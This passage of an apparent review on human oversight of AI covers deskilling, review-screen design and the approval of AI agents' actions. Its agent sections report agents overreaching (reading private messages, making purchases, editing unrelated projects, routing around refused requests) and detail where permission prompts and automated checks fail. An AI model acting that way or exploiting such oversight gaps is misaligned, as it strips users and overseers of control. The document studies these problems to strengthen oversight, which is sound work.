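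A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it has several other possible explanations. Venet Osmani noted in comments published by the Science Media Centre that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Other changes in the departments could also have affected the results. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. The researchers have since described the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

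A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
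| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear difference in either group's results before and after AI. A moderate decline remains possible, partly because some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a decline.

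The two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter for an overseer who uses AI every day and has to work without it when it fails.

Ehsan and colleagues followed an AI system for planning cancer radiotherapy during its first year at a North American hospital group. They held interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions with 42 people. Planning became 15 per cent faster. But by the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who design the radiation plans, said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. The researchers also saw one dosimetrist, who used to draw up three or four alternative plans, stop after one or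 two because the AI's plan looked good enough.

This is good evidence that staff were worried and had changed how they worked, but weak evidence of how much skill they lost. The researchers asked only "a couple of" staff to make a plan without AI, informally and with no comparison group. People who spend a year discussing whether their skills are fading may also become quicker to notice signs of it. Producing fewer alternatives may not be a loss if the first plan is better than it used to be.

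In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the change may be "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less what the AI does well and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Some of the radiotherapy staff had already begun to practise their skills. One made a plan without AI every week, and another had colleagues bet a coffee on what the AI would propose.

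If each of the benefits office's nine overseers worked without the ranking for one three-hour session a month, the sessions would take 27 of their roughly 1,080 monthly working hours, or 2.5 per cent. Van de Sande and colleagues also advise measuring performance with and without AI separately. If the office includes some files with known outcomes in each session, it can see whether the overseers' unaided judgement is getting worse while their results with the AI still look fine.

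## Designing the review step and its records

A badly designed screen can make reviewers slower and less accurate, even in an office with enough well-trained staff. Before the benefits official opens a flagged file, a designer has chosen which documents appear beside the score, whether the score comes first, how much effort an override takes and what the official must write afterwards. These choices affect how much work checking takes and how likely the official is to notice an error.

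### What evidence to show

An official who sees a flag and one reason for it may ask only whether the reason sounds plausible, while one who sees the case for several answers has to compare them. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this difference with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, such reports must explain why the content is illegal, so participants had to pick the legal provision that each post broke.

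One group had no AI help. Another saw a single provision suggested by the AI, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. Everyone with AI help received one correct and one wrong output. When the AI was wrong, 74 per cent of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw a single suggestion. When it was right, the figures were 82 and 87 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments also took longer to use. When the AI was right, the median time was 236 seconds with arguments and 204 with a single suggestion.

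The better design depends on how often the AI is wrong. At face value, the arguments raised the share of correct reports by 28 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so they would increase correct reports overall only if the AI were wrong more than about 14 per cent of the time. In the experiment it was wrong half the time. A benefits office whose ranking is wrong in 2 per cent of files might get fewer correct decisions with the arguments, even though its officials would catch more of the AI's errors. The version with arguments also had no highlighted answer, so it is unclear which of the two differences helped.

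An easier step for the benefits office is to put the two employers' payslips side by side, with the dates visible, so the official can see at once whether the older job has ended.

### Whether the official judges first

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers with the image, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and seldom changed their diagnosis afterwards. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

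Judging first took no longer than seeing the AI's answers from the start, perhaps because people who rarely revised their answers had little to do once the AI's appeared. It was not clearly better either, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists and some of the advice they resisted would have helped them. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start diagnosed only marginally better, because they followed its mistakes as well as its correct advice.

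Another option is to keep the two judgements separate and ask a second person to settle disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculated how this would have worked in 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The two arrangements handled disagreements very differently:

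| When the first person and the AI disagree | Correct if that person decides after seeing the advice | Correct if a second person decides independently |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

The second person did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases. When the AI was wrong, this arrangement was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. On these averages, its advantage disappears if following the AI's wrong advice does about three times as much harm as not following its correct advice. An office that keeps a review step mainly to catch the AI's mistakes should therefore be wary of this arrangement.

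Sending disagreements to a second official also requires more staff. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. If they disagreed on a third of forty files a day, the second official would have about 13 extra files to judge. These should go to an experienced official, since people paired with a poor tie-breaker did worse than they would have done with the AI's advice. Nobody rechecks files on which the first person and the AI agree, so errors they share are not caught.

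### Confidence figures

A confidence figure can direct the official's attention to doubtful outputs, but only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people each worked with one of five AIs. Four were right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's accuracy started at 53 to 57 per cent. It rose to 67 per cent with the AI whose confidence was least informative and to 78 per cent with the one whose confidence was most informative, higher than that AI's own accuracy. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

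The benefits office can use old files to test whether its system's confidence figure separates right outputs from wrong ones. It should draw many random pairs, each with one right and one wrong output, and count how often the right one has the higher figure. If that happens in about half the pairs, the figure is useless and the office should remove it. A reliable figure takes the official a second or two per file to read. But it gives a hurried official a reason to skip files marked "95 per cent", so the office should place some of its seeded errors among those files.

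### Why explanations raise acceptance

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that explanations rarely help people tell right AI outputs from wrong ones, because evaluating every explanation takes effort. People instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. They then accept more of its outputs, both right and wrong.

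An invented example shows why this can look like success. An official reviews 200 outputs, of which 160 are right:

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 112 of 160 | 20 of 40 | 132 |
| With explanations | 128 of 160 | 25 of 40 | 143 |

The official's sensitivity, *d′*, is 0.52 in both rows, so the explanations haven't made it easier to recognise an error. The number of correct decisions has risen only because the official accepts more outputs and most outputs are right, but the official has also missed five more errors.

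Explanations may not help experts either. In one study in Berger and colleagues' data, dermatologists were no more accurate when a diagnosis came with an explanation than when it did not. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that experts do not engage with explanations because they find them frustrating and unhelpful. Many explanations are too technical or have little to do with the task.

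Explanations are more useful when they make checking the AI's output easier than redoing the task. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when they do this and people have a reason to look closely. Suppose an official needs ten minutes to assess a file in full. The explanation "Employment pattern: high risk" saves none of that time, because the official still has to work out what the pattern is. "Wages from two employers in March", with a link to both payslips, takes perhaps half a minute to check.

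A link to the source documents matters more than the wording of the model's stated reason. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) points to evidence that the reasons language models give can misrepresent what produced their outputs. An official who checks the linked payslips doesn't need to know whether the stated reason was the real one.

### Making people think before they accept

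Cognitive forcing means designing a step so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 paid online participants, who saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One version hid the AI's suggestion until the person asked for it, one required a first decision without it, and one made people wait 30 seconds for it. Two other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a note on the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

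The AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions because it had overlooked the key ingredient. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could have found the mistake. Few did:

| | Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient chosen overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an immediate explanation | 8% | 56% |
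| AI with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

With forcing, people followed the wrong suggestion 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent with an immediate explanation. People without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also led people to miss some correct answers when the AI was right. The three forcing versions did not clearly differ, and neither did the two explanation designs.

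Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. People also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's statement that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who liked their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an office that lets staff choose the screen they prefer could end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

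The time a review step adds depends on its design. A 30-second wait on each of forty files loses 20 minutes a day, unless the official uses the wait to read documents such as payslips. Requiring officials to make a first decision before seeing the AI's answer also takes time, but it records their initial judgment, which the office needs to measure reliance on the AI.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Workload ratings on NASA-TLX scales did not differ clearly between the groups.

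The study is weak support for adding questions about assumptions to a review screen. The researchers conclude that these questions reduced over-reliance most effectively, and the group that answered them did accept the fewest faulty outputs. But that group did clearly better only than the "what if" group, not than the people who answered no questions. A further analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback. People rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, which is another reason not to rely on preference.

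### When only an override needs a reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration enforcement actions, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. According to *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) by the campaign group Privacy International, caseworkers who reject a recommendation have to enter an explanation and make sure the tool does not repeat the recommendation, while those who accept it need not explain anything. The group argues that such "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office told the ICO, the data protection regulator, that staff consider each recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

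Having no targets does not remove the difference in effort. Suppose the benefits official considers preventing one wrong decision to be worth 20 minutes of work, and thinks that wrongly overruling the AI is as bad as wrongly agreeing with it. If both choices take the same time, the official should overrule whenever the output is more likely to be wrong than right. If overruling takes *c* minutes longer and a correct decision is worth *B* minutes, the official should overrule only when:

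chance that the output is wrong > ½ + *c* ÷ (2 × *B*)

With a five-minute form, the official needs to be 62.5 per cent sure instead of 50. On a busy day, when a correct decision seems worth only ten minutes of work, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The form therefore biases the official towards accepting, even though the evidence is the same.

This shows that the rule creates an incentive, not how strongly staff respond to it. There seems to be no published experiment that compares this rule with the alternatives, but their costs are easy to estimate. The table assumes forty files a day, four overrides and two minutes for each written reason:

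| Who writes a reason | Writing time per day | Extra writing for an override | Reasons on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who overrule | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 overrides, no agreements |
| Everyone, on every file | 80 minutes | None | 4 overrides, 36 agreements |
| Everyone, on a random tenth of files | 8 minutes | None | About 4, nearly all agreements |

Requiring a reason for every decision would take more than an hour and probably produce a lot of copied text. The random sample takes no more time than the present rule and shows managers why officials agree, which they otherwise never learn. The software should draw the sample after the official has decided. Otherwise, officials will check the chosen files more carefully than the rest.

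A sample would miss most overrides, and some decisions need a full reason every time. An applicant who is refused money should receive a full reason whether or not the AI recommended the refusal. Basing this requirement on what happens to the applicant is fairer than basing it on whether the official agreed with the software.

Other parts of the screen can make it harder to overrule the AI. If its answer is already selected, the official can agree by doing nothing. If the only choices are "accept" and "reject", a doubtful official cannot ask for another document. Some versions of IPIC let staff put a recommendation on hold, and decisions stay on the review screen for a time before they take effect, so staff may have a chance to think again.

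### The work of keeping records

| Record | Work for the overseer | What it can show | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason code | A few seconds | Which objections are common | People pick "other" from a long list |
| Free text | One or more minutes | How the overseer reasoned about an unusual case | Stock phrases |
| Checklist | Seconds per item | Which steps the overseer claims to have taken | Ticking from habit |
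| Sign-off | A short request, then a wait | Who takes responsibility | Each person relies on the other |
| Automatic log | None | What the overseer opened and changed, and when | No evidence of what they understood |

The last column is based mostly on reasoning, because there is little evidence about staff who complete these records for AI systems. Checklists have the best support. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias did. But a doctor working out a diagnosis may respond differently from an official who ticks the same boxes forty times a day.

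Lehle and Kaesmayr propose that audit logs separate what people wrote from what the AI produced, and link each decision to the versions of the instructions and reference material in use at the time. This would help the benefits office, especially if the AI also drafts the official's reasons. Without that separation, an auditor might read a paragraph the AI wrote as proof that a person had thought about the case. The proposal is only a design, and Lehle and Kaesmayr state that they have not tested how it affects practitioners' work.

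An office can reduce the burden by asking for each fact only once. If the log already shows that the official opened both payslips, a box saying "I have checked the payslips" adds work but no information. Someone should also read every record. The tutors who oversaw the AI learning assistant disliked writing comments partly because they could not see what the comments achieved.

### Measuring what a form costs

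Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment is a useful but incomplete model for measuring the burden of a compliance form. Participants had to choose a provision, mark the legal elements that applied, point to evidence in the post, choose an action such as removal and consider whether that action was proportionate. The researchers recorded accuracy and time, and two trained coders rated participants' written reasons on coverage, proportionality, depth and overall quality.

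Neither kind of AI help clearly improved the reasons people gave, compared with unaided reporting. The researchers suggest that the form's structured fields had already prompted everyone to cover the main points. When the AI was wrong, many more people chose the wrong provision, but the reasons were not clearly worse. An auditor who reads only the reasons might therefore miss many bad decisions.

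The study provides less evidence about effort. Participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration, but the paper does not report the results. It compares decision times only between the two kinds of AI help, so it is unclear whether people completed the form faster with either kind than without AI. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the study cannot show whether AI help increased false reports. Almost nobody used the option for posts outside the form's scope, possibly because of a fault in the interface.

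The participants were paid for a single session of 10 to 15 minutes, whereas staff who complete the same form every day will get faster and may start to reuse their sentences. The benefits office should log the time spent on each field, ask staff to rate their workload after every ten forms, and have two people rate a sample of the reasons. It should also keep some officials on the old form for comparison and repeat the measurements after two months.

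### Redesigning the override form

In the benefits office, agreeing with the ranking takes one click, while overruling it means filling in a form that takes five minutes. The redesign below uses one short form for both. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | Before, when overruling | After, for either decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open the form and retype the case number | 40 s | Automatic |
| Copy the income figures | 50 s | Automatic |
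| Choose a reason code | 30 s, from 30 codes | 10 s, from 8 codes |
| Mark the document that settled the question | Not required | 10 s |
| Write a justification | 2 min 30 s | 1 min, on a random tenth of files |
| Ask the team leader to sign off | 30 s | Not required |
| Total | 5 steps, 5 min | 2 steps, 20 s (3 steps, 1 min 20 s if sampled) |

With four overrides among forty files, the old form takes 20 minutes a day. The new one takes about 17 minutes: 20 seconds on every file and an extra minute on four of them. The saving is small because officials now also record something when they agree. The larger change is that overruling takes no longer than agreeing. If the AI makes more errors one week and the official needs to overrule it eight times a day, the old form would take 40 minutes a day and the new one still about 17.

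The team leader now reads the sampled justifications and looks at the documents the officials marked, instead of approving each override in advance. Refusals still need a full written reason for the applicant. Writing it takes the same time under both designs and is not included in the table.

Officials using the new form might mark the first payslip on every file without reading it, which would leave forty neat but meaningless entries in the log. They might also overrule the AI too readily because the form makes it quick, and add more errors than they remove. Before adopting the form, the office should give it to half the officials for a month, plant the same errors in both groups' files and have a second expert check every override.

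## Approving the actions of AI agents

The benefits official has so far checked one output per file, the score from the ranking. AI agents require a different kind of review. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a file system, an email account or a payment service, and chooses its own steps towards a goal. An agent told to complete a file might open the application, request a missing payslip, update the record and write to the applicant. Many agents ask for permission before some of these steps, so one task can require dozens of approvals.

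### What a permission prompt asks

A permission prompt shows the agent's next action and lets the user allow or refuse it. To answer well, the user needs to know what the action will do, whether it fits the task and whether anyone can reverse it. For example, an official who reads "Send the applicant a letter asking for her March payslip?" can see who will receive what, and knows whether the payslip is already in the file.

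AI agents often ask software developers to approve commands such as "python3 setup.py". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this prompt as an example of an opaque one. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so the user approves instructions they have not seen. Longer prompts can be just as hard to judge. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displays a script of several commands. The prompt also includes an option to stop being asked about the command that edits files, and a user who accepts may be agreeing to later edits of quite different files.

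### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people notice when such a request is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

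Only 143 of the people shown a dangerous command, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. About 17 per cent of people who saw the command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue could explain that decline, but so could differences between the testers, because each met only one dangerous command. Those who had got through 50 prompts before meeting it may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when the command would appear.

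The testers also added very little to the automated check. Of the 116 commands it let through, they had blocked only six, about 5 per cent. An ordinary permission prompt placed behind such a check will therefore probably not catch much of what the check lets through.

The 13.6 per cent figure may not hold for developers in general, because the testers were working outside their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone whose own files are at risk may read more closely. Anthropic was also justifying a product change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. It does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot tell whether the testers failed to recognise danger or were inclined to accept. Still, the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is so wide that correcting for these problems would probably not reverse it.

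In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. A high approval rate alone does not prove inattention, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, so they do push back at times, but they may be rejecting a plan because they want the task done another way rather than because they have spotted a danger.

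About 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people with no software background on more readable requests. In a simulation, 113 participants supervised an agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

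One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model passed on, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Asked when a model escalated | Set rules in advance |
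|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The first group's approval rate was 40 per cent overall but varied widely between actions. Of its 34 members, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were away. Without the airport call, the approval rate is 32 per cent. Some of the "errors" are therefore disagreements about what counts as helpful.

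The rules protected people less than expected because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. After adjustment, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group than among participants who were asked every time (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

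Yan cannot say why the rules group approved so much. The 67 per cent is partly due to selection, since people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. Selection does not explain the lower total, which includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan also added participants to the rules group later to even up the numbers, but the result was similar in the original random sample, which had only 16 people in that group. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

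### Why the two detection rates differ

Participants in the simulated day blocked 60 per cent of overreaching actions, while the coding testers blocked 14 per cent of dangerous commands. The difference is probably due in large part to how often bad requests appeared. More than a third of the requests in the simulated day overreached, so participants soon had reason to expect another. The coding testers each saw only one bad request, some after dozens of harmless ones, and people miss rare targets more often, as the mammogram readers did.

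The tasks also differed. Yan's participants only had to supervise the agent for a few minutes, and they had just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and each prompt delayed them. They also had to interpret commands, whereas Yan's prompts described actions in plain language. However, the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, which should have made detection easier.

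Nobody has varied these features one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the rarity of unsafe requests is not the whole explanation. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, yet people who saw a conventional short prompt approved 55 per cent of those. Seeing unsafe requests often does not help people much if the prompt leaves out what makes the action dangerous.

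An office whose agent makes one bad request in 500 should expect results closer to the 14 per cent than to the 60 per cent. It could measure its own result by planting errors among the requests in sessions of normal length.

### What people say about the prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading and approving each request "exhausting", and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

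Seventy per cent of respondents said that they pay close attention to permissions. This is hard to reconcile with the coding testers' results, although the two groups were different people. Respondents do seem to save their attention for certain requests. About 77 per cent check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62 per cent would never give it sensitive data. This is a sensible way to limit effort, but it depends on prompts that show what kind of request is being made, which a prompt such as "python3 setup.py" does not.

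Refusing requests can also create work. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. Clicking "deny" rules out one action, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a workspace to change one project and found that it had also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the task did not include.

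Prompts are only part of how developers oversee agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight in their interviews: setting limits before the work starts, planning it with the agent, watching it in real time and reviewing the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly divides oversight into auditing, monitoring and steering. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked most about reviewing results and seldom watched agents at work, possibly because they gave them small, quick tasks. One said that an agent that had gone wrong could rarely be put back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

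In 12 interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and after the AI had done well several times. Some noticed this only when something went wrong. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. In the same researchers' coding experiment, the extra care after a failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence at most.

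Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Harm was confirmed in 158 of them. Failures in users' review of the agents' actions contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt had not given them enough information; some cases involved both. Among cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved losses that could not be fully recovered. People tend to report problems rather than uneventful use, so these figures describe how damage happens but do not measure how often.

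### Does agent design wear overseers down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) blames the design of agents for much of the difficulty of overseeing them, and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time, while the screen shows more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can read. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual judgements. The paper also applies Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents, arguing that the less of the work people do themselves, the less prepared they are to correct it.

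They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use approvals to evaluate agents and may use them in training. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the developer counts each approval as a success, later versions may produce more summaries of that kind. Users would then scrutinise them even less.

The testers' results and the interviews fit a loss of attention over a session or with familiarity, but the evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. For that, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays. They present the training loop as a possibility and give no example of an agent that has become harder to oversee this way. A developer could test for the loop by later auditing the outputs that users approve fastest. Salerno and colleagues give a reason to worry about it, since repeated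 approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and software that learns a user's preferences from them would get those preferences wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Many Claude Code users have adapted by switching off the approval prompts. Mitchell and colleagues agree that screen design matters, but point out that no screen can make up for a session that is too long. They want employers to provide breaks, rotation and practice without AI, and to stop rewarding people for the volume of work they approve. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same, though they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the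 data to judge staff.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the person still has to do | Evidence that people stop more harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts, through rules or escalation | Set rules, answer the remaining prompts | None; rules did worse in one experiment |
| Plan review | Read one longer document | None |
| Checkpoints during the task | Pause a few times per task | Tested for time and preference |
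| Prompts that state consequences | Read for about twice as long per prompt | One small experiment, promising |
| Undo | Review all changes at the end | Tested on agents' self-correction |
| Automated check | Answer when the check escalates | The check itself does far better than people |

Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18, even though fewer prompts should reduce fatigue. The reduction may have been too small, and the day too short, for fatigue to matter. Rules save effort only if they decide requests without asking the user. In Yan's experiment, only 10 of 35 people chose a "never" rule for private information, though it would have blocked every overreaching action in that category and no necessary one. Participants could not have known this in advance. An employer that has seen hundreds of an agent's requests is better placed to write such rules than an individual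 on the first day.

Plan review replaces many small approval decisions with one larger one, made when changing course is still easy. However, the agent may not follow the plan. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed the plan accurately described the agent's work and used it to judge the result. A plan can also include a reasonable step, such as "Tidy up duplicate records", that does not specify which records the agent will delete.

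Instead of approving every step or looking only at the end, users can check an agent's work at intermediate checkpoints. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time. A simplified version shows why checking at intervals can be fastest. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds, each with a 3 per cent chance of error. A check takes 30 seconds and catches any error, and the agent then repeats everything since the last check. Checking every six steps takes about 15 minutes on average, compared with about 26 minutes for checking after every step or only at the end.

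In one experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time with checkpoints along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred the checkpoints. The benefit depends on how often the agent errs and on whether people notice the errors at each checkpoint. A more reliable agent needs fewer checkpoints. A harmful action taken between two checkpoints will already have happened by the time the person reviews it.

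Better prompts address a different problem. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four prompts:

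| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Raw NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 27 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 32 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 44 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 43 |

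Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Stating the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") may have helped more, but compared with the log, the adjusted difference ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. At 50 prompts a day, the fuller prompt would also take about 28 minutes, compared with 14 for the short one, and nobody has tested whether people would still read the fiftieth. The fuller prompt makes more sense for a few important actions than for all of them.

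If users can undo an agent's actions, the agent doesn't need to ask for approval of many of them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of the 11 tasks that contained it. In the other three, the damage stayed in the list of changes, where the user would have to spot it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. But some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a password or sending a letter that the recipient has already read.

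Automated checks have the best evidence and put the least work on people. Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model did the grading.

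The earlier account by Anthropic discloses more about what such a check misses. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for example whether a request to "clean up" meant "delete".

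Questions about what the user meant are good to leave to people, because only the user knows the answer. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This division of labour is reasonable, but no experiment has shown that people become good reviewers when an agent asks them rarely and only about important things.

### Dividing up the agent's actions

The benefits office could decide in advance how its agent handles each kind of action, so that officials do not have to set rules or answer prompts for all of them:

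| Action | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Read the application, compare payslips, draft a letter | No prompt; the software keeps a log |
| Update the applicant's record | Held until the official reviews all changes to the file together |
| Write to an employer | Checkpoint, with the full letter and the reason for it |
| Release, stop or reduce a payment | The official always decides, with the amount, date and evidence shown |
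| Open files unrelated to the case | Never |

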